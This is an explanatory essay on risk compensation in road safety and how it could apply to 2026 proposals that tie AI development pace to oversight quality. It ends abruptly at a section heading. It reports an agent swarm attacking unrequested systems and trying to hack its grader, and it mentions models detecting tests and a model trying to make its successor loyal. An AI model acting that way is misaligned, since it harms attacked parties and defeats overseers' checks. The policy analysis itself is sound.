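# Risk compensation when AI-assisted oversight is used to justify faster AI development

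## What is risk compensation, and how could it apply to AI oversight?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when something makes them safer. The added risk can offset some or all of the safety gain, or even exceed it. Researchers have studied the effect mostly on roads, but it can arise wherever people trade safety against something else they want, such as speed. It may apply to the development of advanced AI, because some governance proposals would let developers go faster as oversight improves, and much of that improvement may come from AI itself. The net effect on safety would then depend on how much risk the extra speed adds.

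Road lighting is an everyday example of risk compensation. Bjørnskau and Fosser (1996) measured drivers' speed and attention on a stretch of Norway's E-18 road before and after it got street lights, using an unlit section of the same road as a control. Drivers went a little faster and paid less attention once the road was lit. According to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, the study used radar to record the speed of about 274,000 vehicles, and questionnaires and video of cars drifting within their lanes to gauge attention. Across the evaluations Vrolix cites, lighting a dark road still cut fatal accidents in darkness by 64% on average. That figure already includes the effect of drivers' responses, so lighting would presumably have saved more lives if drivers had stayed as slow and alert as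 before.

Driving faster on a lit road can be reasonable, because lighting reduces the chance of a crash. The economist David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, treats compensation as an application of the law of demand: people buy more of something when its price falls, and similarly they drive faster when doing so is less dangerous. People also take more care when the danger rises. Henderson recalls slowing from 65 or 70 mph to 55 so that his daughter, who was about seven, could unbuckle and reach for a book in the back of the car.

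Economists call risk compensation in response to safety regulation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of US car safety rules found that riskier driving had cancelled the whole benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour but a much larger safety gain from the engineering changes. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

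Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim than risk compensation, and one can take risk compensation seriously without believing it. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. People keep comparing the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and adjust their behaviour to close the gap, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. A safety measure that doesn't change the accepted level should therefore have no lasting effect. Peltzman's theory does not predict that changes in behaviour will cancel the whole benefit. Vrolix also reports a standing objection that Wilde's theory does not explain in detail how people set their accepted level of risk, or how anyone could measure it.

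### The offset share

For policy, the useful number is the offset share, the part of an expected safety gain that changed behaviour takes away:

Offset share = 1 − (actual risk reduction ÷ risk reduction expected had behaviour not changed)

If engineers expect a device to cut crashes by 40% but crashes fall by only 10%, the offset share is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. A share of 0% means crashes fell as much as expected, 100% means they didn't fall at all, and more than 100% means they rose. The share can also be negative, meaning crashes fell more than expected, because people sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more care.

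This is a rearrangement of a formula from Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change expected on engineering grounds. The parameter f stands for the reaction of road users, and the offset share is −f. One experiment that Evans describes gives a feel for the arithmetic. Drivers waiting at a crossing chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with the car's full acceleration and sometimes with the acceleration restricted. Full acceleration was worth an extra 0.50 seconds of margin. Drivers who had it accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, and so spent 74% of the gain. (That is a share of a time margin. The share of crash risk could be different.)

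The formula is harder to apply outside an experiment, because nobody observes what would have happened if behaviour had stayed the same. Somebody has to estimate that outcome, and the estimate can be wrong.

The answer also depends on how one counts risk. Suppose better oversight halves the chance that a newly released AI model causes a serious accident, from 2% to 1%, and the developer responds by releasing ten models a year instead of five. Risk per model has fallen by half, as expected, so the offset share is 0% by that measure. But the chance of a serious accident in a given year is still about 10%, so the offset share measured per year is 100%. A developer could truthfully report an offset share of 0% even though the public faced the same yearly risk as before. Risk per year is usually the better measure for questions about the pace of AI development, since pace is what changes.

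A high offset share is not necessarily bad. Henderson points out that getting somewhere sooner is itself a benefit, and that Peltzman asked only whether the car rules had achieved their stated aim. Similarly, a society might knowingly give up a safety gain from AI oversight to get new medicines earlier, but it would then be wrong to keep saying that the oversight had made it safer.

### From roads to AI development

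*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build them in stages, beginning with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Later training turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. Along the way, developers and outside testers run *capability evaluations* to test what the model can do, including harmful things such as breaking into computer systems. Some regimes would also ask for a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps to build even better AI.

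*AI-assisted oversight* is the use of AI by regulators, auditors or developers' own safety staff to test, monitor or review AI systems. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced systems grow. The two meet in what can be called the *permission argument*:

1. The pace of AI development should not exceed what oversight can handle.
2. AI makes oversight faster or better.
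3. So the pace may rise. (Risk compensation enters here.)

Step 1 has wide support. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that scaling a technology up slowly gives people time to mitigate its harms, and that this view is widespread among frontier AI developers. In the version of its model that includes mitigation, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, and wider use may slow that change but never speeds it up. Mitigation here includes economic policies and legal rules as well as technical fixes, and those policies and rules also take time. AI can shorten the wait for test results, but it is much less clear that it can shorten the wait for new laws.

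For step 2, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several mechanisms, which are possibilities rather than measured gains. AI could take over routine coding and experiments, leaving human researchers more time for oversight. AI agents produce logs and other records that make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Automated tools could outperform human overseers or cost less. They could also monitor continuously, which human overseers couldn't sustain and people being monitored wouldn't tolerate. More capable systems might also make fewer errors and so need less checking.

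A further difficulty with step 2 is that oversight can improve in absolute terms and still fall behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example based partly on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Computing power grows eightfold over 18 months, and recursive self-improvement compounds the growth, so that research runs ten times faster by the end. At full speed, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to research and 5% to safety. Its safety knowledge grows throughout and reduces every later hazard. Even so, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, which, if it stayed constant, would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. The numbers are assumptions, not a forecast, but "better" in step 2 has to mean better relative to the systems under oversight, not just better than last year's tools.

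The permission argument differs from the road cases at step 3. Nobody told the Norwegian drivers to speed up, but under a pacing rule, extra speed is the declared purpose of the oversight improvement, or at least its reward. A rule might be a *milestone gate*, which forbids developers to pass a capability limit until oversight has reached a stated milestone, or a *risk ceiling*, which permits any pace so long as assessed risk stays below a fixed level. Either way, the rule has a *pass-through*, the fraction of a measured oversight gain that it turns into permitted speed. If the pass-through is below 100%, the rest of the gain can serve as a *safety margin*, meaning time, capacity or strength held in reserve in case the risk estimate is wrong.

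The traffic literature offers a rough checklist for judging whether developers would use the permission. James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described the theory as holding that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions, and Vrolix sets out the four conditions that Hedlund thought made this likely. People must notice the safety measure, it must affect them physically or in how they feel about the risk, they must have a motive to change what they do, and they must be free to change it. A pacing rule that rewards better oversight with speed largely meets three of these conditions by design, because developers learn of the gain through the rule, the gain alters their schedule, and the rule relaxes the control that would have prevented a response. The remaining condition is motive, which commercial competition may well supply.

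Risk compensation requires *restraint*, the gap between what a developer does and what it would do if safety were no concern. A company already moving as fast as its money and computing power allow cannot speed up in response to better oversight, so the oversight improves safety without that offsetting risk.

The AI literature has so far mentioned this behavioural effect more than it has measured it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past industrial disasters to AI, notes in passing that seatbelts and other safety features can lead operators to take more risks, but it gives no estimate for AI. It also warns that people easily confuse performance improvements with safety improvements, which is relevant to step 2.

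### Three things called "better oversight"

The phrase covers faster review, a lower miss rate and wider coverage, and the permission argument works differently for each. Suppose a developer releases twenty models a year and one in ten has a dangerous flaw. The *miss rate* of pre-release review, meaning the share of dangerous flaws it fails to catch, is one in five. On average, two flawed models a year come up for review and 0.4 of them get through.

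Now let AI cut the review from thirty days to three, with the same tests and the same miss rate. If the developer keeps to twenty releases, 0.4 flawed models a year still get through. If it uses the time to release forty, the figure is 0.8. There was no safety gain to offset, so the offset share has no meaning here, and every bit of acceleration is extra risk. Reviewers could spend the saved days on more tests, which might lower the miss rate, but then the days are no longer available for speed. (Speed does protect people directly when a system is already running, since an alarm after a minute leaves less time for damage than an alarm after a week.)

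Suppose instead that AI halves the miss rate, to one flaw in ten. At twenty releases a year, 0.2 flawed models get through, down from 0.4. At forty releases, the number returns to 0.4 and the offset share is 100%. This assumes that review stays as accurate at the higher pace, which is optimistic.

Wider coverage means examining what nobody examined before, such as models that a developer uses only internally or a system's behaviour after release. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight today is mainly retrospective and relies on what the regulated company chooses to supply. It recommends that regulators observe autonomous AI while it operates, with clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the power to suspend use. It considers this practical only through automation, and cites the Mills Review's recommendation that the Financial Conduct Authority, a British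 financial regulator, develop a supervisory model that uses AI agents. The gain could be large if many flaws lie outside what current reviews cover. It also depends on reviewers having expertise, complete information and the practical ability to act. Without these, the paper warns, oversight can turn into formal compliance.

### Moral hazard and crowding out

Risk compensation is often confused with moral hazard, which arises when someone takes more risk because another party bears the loss. Insurance is the standard example. Vrolix explains that the insurer cannot observe how carefully a policyholder drives, and the policyholder has less reason to take care. But the policy does not make the car any safer. An AI developer that expects the public to bear most of the harm from a disaster faces a similar incentive, whether or not oversight improves. Moral hazard and risk compensation can also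 occur together. A driver who speeds up because of a new seat belt is compensating, and pedestrians bear part of the added danger.

Crowding out happens when one party's safety work leads another to do less of its own. If a government institute builds better tests for dangerous capabilities and a developer then cuts its own testing team, total safety effort rises by less than the institute put in. The developer may still be releasing as many models as before, at the same level of capability. In risk compensation, by contrast, the safety work stays in place and the developer builds or releases something more dangerous because of it. An offset share calculated from accident figures alone would combine the two effects. To separate them, an investigator would need records of how fast the developer moved and how much it spent on safety.

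## Which proposals tie the pace of AI development to the quality of oversight?

Several proposals from 2026 would tie the pace of AI development to the quality of oversight, but they differ on what has to improve before developers may go faster. Other pacing rules do not depend on the quality of oversight. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out options for US regulation.

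That post sorts pacing rules by what they act on (such as capability scores, computing power or risk estimates), how they apply pressure, who enforces them, who audits and what the auditor may see. For risk compensation, it is more useful to sort them by how better oversight affects the permitted pace.

| Rule | What it restricts | Effect of better oversight on permitted pace |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone gate | Capability beyond a set limit | None until oversight reaches the milestone, then the limit moves up |
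| Risk ceiling | Assessed risk over a period | Pace can rise whenever assessors lower their estimate |
| Forecast trigger | Development, once forecasts show enough danger | Up or down, depending on which errors the forecasts stop making |
| Automatability trigger | Nothing, until AI can automate compliance | The rule takes effect sooner |
| Compute share | Computing power spent on making models more capable | None |
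| Minimum model age | Use of new models in AI research | None |
| Pause | Any further gain in frontier capabilities | None until somebody ends the pause |

Better oversight can support either faster or slower AI development. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast the danger. Safety progress reduces the need for restraint, but better risk evaluation may increase it, because better tests can find dangers that nobody had noticed.

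### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

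He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more informative. He thought that gaining even a year or two by slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on *alignment* (getting AI systems to behave as intended).

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main provisions:

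1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
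3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, and check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Above certain levels of capability, the government stops companies from training or deploying a model unless there are "corresponding improvements in safety and security".

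Better tests do not shorten the waiting period. Under the last principle, however, better oversight could make a model acceptable this year that was too capable for last year's safeguards. How much faster developers could go depends on what counts as a "corresponding" improvement. If regulators let capabilities rise enough to use up each gain in safety, the pass-through is 100% and the safety margin does not grow. A stricter standard would keep some of each gain as extra margin.

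Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly supports this condition in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This liability would give a developer some reason to hold back even where the rule let it proceed. Mowshowitz is less convinced by Amodei's underlying premise that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

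### Milestone gates

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a gate based on a single technical measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He argues that surprising new capabilities mostly come from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a common measure of general intelligence, however much of the development process AI has taken over.

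Pachocki proposes "common limits" that developers commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour (passage in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Further limits would follow. He proposes them because he expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to become better at detecting when they are being tested.

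Under such a gate, a partial improvement in monitoring does not allow faster development. Reaching the milestone lifts the whole limit at once. Monitoring that exceeds the milestone allows no further speedup until the next limit, so the surplus is a safety margin while it lasts. If monitoring reaches the milestone before any developer reaches the limit, the gate causes no delay.

Choosing the milestone is difficult because researchers can test a new monitor only on models below the limit, but passing the test permits them to build models above it. Pachocki himself forecasts that checks on alignment will weaken as models improve. A monitor that works well on today's models might therefore meet the milestone and still have a much higher miss rate on the models it was supposed to make safe. A stricter gate could require evidence that the monitor keeps working as capabilities grow, but that evidence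 is harder to get.

The yardstick has problems too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining would also leave later training free, and better algorithms would go on accumulating while the limit held. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone is not enough. (Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has objections of his own to limits of this kind.)

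On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI proposed a more general rule that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, contains this rule and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, quotes the rule and notes that it is close to Amodei's position.

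Someone has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and developers have a large financial stake in that decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies most strongly to Pachocki's limits, which are commitments among developers. Amodei's legislation would give the government the power to block a model.

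### Risk ceilings

The fourth and most ambitious option in the AI Futures Project's August post is a risk ceiling, which limits the estimated danger itself rather than an intermediate measure such as perplexity. Outside assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate the *existential risk* (here, the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI) that the company's operations would create over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. It could then require, for example, that each company stay below 1% existential risk per month.

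The 1% comes from illustrative guesses. One is that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Another is that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out at roughly 1% per company per month, for a combined risk of about 42% over the 18 months. The early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the monthly maximum would have to be higher than the average.

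The AI Futures Project calls this limit on risk "enormously high". For comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. The limit reflects what the group thinks the US could achieve alone, and it would change with events abroad. If China sped up, the US could raise the limit, allowing more risk without any improvement in oversight.

When safeguards improve, the estimated risk falls further below the ceiling, and the developer can speed up until the estimate is back where it was. The ceiling responds to smaller improvements than a gate does, but it depends more on the estimate being right. An ineffective safeguard that convinces the assessors lowers the estimate as much as an effective one. Conversely, if AI-assisted auditors begin to catch dangerous behaviour that earlier auditors missed, the estimate rises and the developer has to slow down,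 even though its systems are no more dangerous than before.

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a related rule, under which the protective measures in place would determine how fast development could go, and better protection would allow a faster pace. The rule's effect would depend heavily on whether the regulator counted protections that existed on paper or only those it had seen working.

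### Triggers for starting regulation

In June 2026, the economist Jason Abaluck proposed using AI-generated forecasts to trigger regulation. Better forecasts would let development continue for longer if they reduced false alarms, and would bring restrictions sooner if they caught more real dangers. AI systems would also be helping to determine when AI needs restraining, so if they underestimated the danger from systems like themselves, the restrictions might come too late or not at all.

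The Institute for Law and AI has proposed "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until AI can automate the work of complying with it. Progress in AI-assisted oversight therefore brings the rule into force earlier. Developers don't have to follow the rule until then, so slow progress on oversight tools prolongs the time they operate without it. If dangerous capabilities arrive before the compliance tools do, the rule comes too late to deal with them.

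### Who makes the permission argument?

The permission argument has three steps: oversight should limit the pace of AI development, AI improves oversight, and the pace may therefore rise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, comes closest to stating the conclusion. He defines pacing as a choice of speed, in which we "go faster if we're comfortable with security and resilience" and slower if acceleration would overwhelm institutions. This covers the first and last steps but leaves open whether the added security would come from AI.

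The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a reason to advance capabilities when they have a strong safety case. It expects AI to help auditors, and perhaps to do some audits alone. It also argues that more time with capable AI would help safety research. It makes these three points in different places in its post and does not combine them to argue that AI-assisted auditing justifies a faster pace, but a company under the proposed risk ceiling could make that argument to the assessors.

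Pachocki, and Altman and Brockman, propose rules that would tie the pace of AI development to the quality of oversight. Amodei's proposal would too, although he argues for slowing capabilities down because prevention is behind. He does expect AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. The Institute for Law and AI relies on the idea that AI will make compliance easier, but uses it to decide when a rule should begin rather than how fast development may go.

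Not all of these people are arguing for acceleration. But for estimating the offset share, their intentions matter less than what the rule permits. If an oversight condition is all that holds a developer back, the developer will speed up once the condition is met, whatever its purpose was.

### The case for letting pace follow safety

Delay has real downsides. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a rule that held development back after the danger had passed would lead to many preventable deaths. He also argues that holding back could leave authoritarian governments with the most powerful AI.

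A risk ceiling also gives companies a reason to invest in safety, because a company that lowers its assessed risk can develop faster. Under a fixed limit, a company that finds a better way to control its models gains no extra speed. The ceiling rewards safety choices that would otherwise only cost the company money. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, which would lower the assessed risk of each. The ceiling also rewards responses that are more targeted than slowing down. A company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should withdraw the model, and under a ceiling it would have to take a step of that kind to bring its risk estimate back down.

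A month of delay is more useful once AI can contribute to alignment research, and the risk of going too fast is also higher by then. A well-run ceiling would let development move quickly through the safer stages and slow it when the danger rose. A constant cap on computing power would add most of its extra time early, when it is less useful.

These are good arguments if the assessments are accurate. The August post warned that they might not be, because companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, assessors might not be competent, and a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. By November, one of the group's own writers opposed using such rules for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model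 is safe, and that companies under pressure to continue would probably carry on much as before but "with a stamp of approval".

Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. If a bad test result can halt development, companies also have less reason to run models on tasks where they might behave badly, such as tests of hacking ability, which could reduce the evidence that oversight depends on. Westover still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, but alongside other considerations, including the danger that somebody steals a company's models or algorithms.

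### Rules that ignore the quality of oversight

The main alternatives restrict something easier to check than safety. One of them, a *compute share*, limits the fraction of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that at least 70% go to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, with the safety results published so that a company could not secretly use that share to gain an advantage. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a later, more detailed version, in which companies would log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's illustrative case, capabilities research falls from 64% of computing power to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

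Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in capabilities driven by AI systems doing AI research. They do not think the extra year would be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

If AI-assisted auditors halved their miss rate, a developer under the 15% cap would still have 15%, so the gain could not go into a larger research budget. Larsen and Dean still want AI to help people classify the jobs. A developer can get more out of the same share as its algorithms improve. A commenter from the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of chips.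 The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as measured capabilities grew, but not as oversight improved.

A *minimum model age* bars companies from using their newest models for AI research. The August post suggested nine months, and Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version. Such a rule slows development most when AI contributes most to research, which is also when development is likely to be most dangerous. It may let the public see a model before the developer can use it to build the next one. It would also preserve the benefit of faster testing. If AI cut a 30-day review to three days, a developer with a 60-day wait would have 27 extra days for tests but could not use the model for research any sooner.

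Forecasts suggest, however, that short waits would slow AI development only slightly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It projects a delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) of only about four months because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland reports similar projections, in which a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and both estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Neither reaches the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing, though the waiting period is only one of his five principles. Anthropic's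 own voluntary wait is shorter, at 14 days.

### The argument for a pause

The strictest rule is a pause. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers until the government was ready to enforce something better. Lifland, who works at the group, now argues that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. In his view, the second step of the permission argument is too weak to support the third.

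The US does not lead China by many years, so a slowdown that long would require an international agreement. A pause would buy time to negotiate one and show China that the US was serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for stopping by comparing AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not help enough if the driver can't see the edge.

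Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states developing it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht worries that development would resume later in a worse position. According to the August post, the US leads China in capabilities by about 4 to 8 months, and China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, since much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On those figures, the US could pause alone for about a year before losing its lead.

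Lifland's proposed pause also ultimately depends on oversight. He wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely", a far more demanding milestone than a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. His pause would require much stronger evidence than Pachocki's gate before development continues, and it would stop development now rather than at a future limit.

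## Do people take more risk when they are made safer?

Drivers often take more risk when their cars or roads become safer, but usually not enough to cancel the whole gain. Some estimates for seat belts put the share of the gain cancelled close to 0%, while a large study of painted pedestrian crossings implies more than 100%. Estimates for the same device also differ, largely because researchers disagree about how many people would have died if nobody had changed their behaviour.

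### Peltzman's predicted and actual deaths

From the mid-1960s the US government required car makers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. To check whether this saving had happened, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules.

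Peltzman used a statistical model of road deaths before regulation. According to Vrolix, the model related deaths to alcohol, youth, speed, the cost of an accident, income and a time trend. Peltzman projected it into the regulated years, up to 1972, and compared the projection with actual deaths. If the safety devices had worked as the engineers expected, actual deaths should have been well below the projection.

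In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), Peltzman said he was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The national figures gave some evidence that fewer drivers had died but more pedestrians and cyclists had. Crashes that only damaged property also became more common. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, by the economist Randall Kroszner, attributes the pattern to crashes becoming more frequent but less harmful to drivers, which left total deaths unchanged.

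That would be an offset share of 100%. But the comparison of deaths is only indirect evidence about how people drove, since the projection could have been too low. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a version for the American Enterprise Institute, Peltzman (1975) made the more modest claim that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

In an exchange published as Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, H. C. Joksch reconstructed the equations behind Peltzman's projection and found them too unstable to use for prediction. The estimated saving is the projected deaths minus the actual deaths, so it is unstable too. Suppose 50,000 people die. If the model projected 50,000 deaths, the rules appear to have saved nobody, but a slightly different model that projected 55,000 would make it appear that they saved 5,000. Joksch also objected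 that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his comparison between states disagreed with his national trends.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, thought that Peltzman's model, data and theory of driver behaviour were all wrong. For example, motorcyclists count as people outside the car, so more motorcycling raises "non-occupant" deaths even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson allowed for this and removed some doubtful measures, the same kind of model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

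Later studies with more data mostly contradicted Peltzman. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model on a richer data set and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham found a partial offset, in the form of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, after extending the period to 1981 and adding road type, truck traffic and car weight. Peltzman replied to Joksch in the same journal issue and, according to Chicago Booth, later accepted criticisms of how he had used the data. His figure of a 100% offset is no longer a good estimate for those rules, although studies of seat-belt laws have also found that harm shifted to people outside the car.

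### Seat-belt laws

Requiring manufacturers to install belts did not make people wear them. Many countries and US states later made wearing them compulsory, which gave researchers a second chance to look for risk compensation. Vrolix describes work by Harvey and Durbin on Britain, and by Evans and Graham and by Garbacz on the US. (This is the economist William Evans, not Leonard Evans, whose formula gives the offset share.)

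| Study | Data | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin (1986) | Britain, monthly, 1969–1984 | Driver casualties down 23% | Pedestrian deaths up 7.8%, cyclist deaths up 13.4% |
| Evans and Graham (1991) | 50 US states, 1975–1987 | Deaths down about 8% | Pedestrian deaths up 8.7%, cyclist deaths up 14.3%, motorcyclist deaths up 3.4% |
| Garbacz (1992) | US, 1987 | No significant effect | Deaths up |

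The increases that Evans and Graham report come from states with weaker laws, where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only if they had stopped the car for another reason. Far more people died inside cars than outside them, so the percentages do not cancel out. Suppose that of every 100 road deaths, 75 are car occupants, 15 are pedestrians, 8 are motorcyclists and 2 are cyclists, which is roughly the American mix of the time. An 8% fall in occupant deaths saves six lives, and the increases among the others add about two deaths. The offset share is then about a third, and all the added deaths are among people the belt does not protect.

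Even a third may be too high, because something else could have raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about their own figures for this reason. To address this problem, Adams compared vehicles in Britain that the law covered with those it did not, and found a worsening in the covered group. When Shannon and Szatmari adjusted for the distance each kind of vehicle had travelled, part of the increase disappeared.

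Direct observation of drivers gives mixed results as well. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which habitual non-wearers buckled up at the researcher's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. Habitual non-wearers are not typical drivers, but the result is relevant because a seat-belt law changes their habits most. But Evans reports, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, that field studies found no difference in how people drove when the law made them wear belts, and that a test-track study found no systematic change in speed. From these studies and the accident figures, he puts the feedback parameter for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which is an offset share between 10% and −20%. A negative share means that drivers became more careful,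 perhaps because fastening the belt reminded them that they could crash.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are much less confident in the usual evidence for seat belts. They note that crash tests and police reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. Only part of this gap, and perhaps a small part, is due to drivers taking more risk because they feel safer. Careful people are also more likely to buckle up, so some of the apparent benefit of belts comes from careful driving, and police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

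Cohen and Einav (2003) avoided some of these problems by using the fact that US states introduced belt laws in different years. Maheshri and Winston consider this a sound way to estimate the effect on total deaths, and say that a 2024 update by Anderson, Liang and Sabia, with 22 more years of data, gave consistent results. Cohen and Einav found a smaller benefit than crash-based studies did, but according to *Peltzman Effect*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, they found no evidence that belts made people drive more dangerously. A safety measure can therefore fall short of its forecast without any risk compensation, because the forecast was too high. Forecasts of how much AI will improve oversight could be too high in the same way.

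### Wilde's feedback loop

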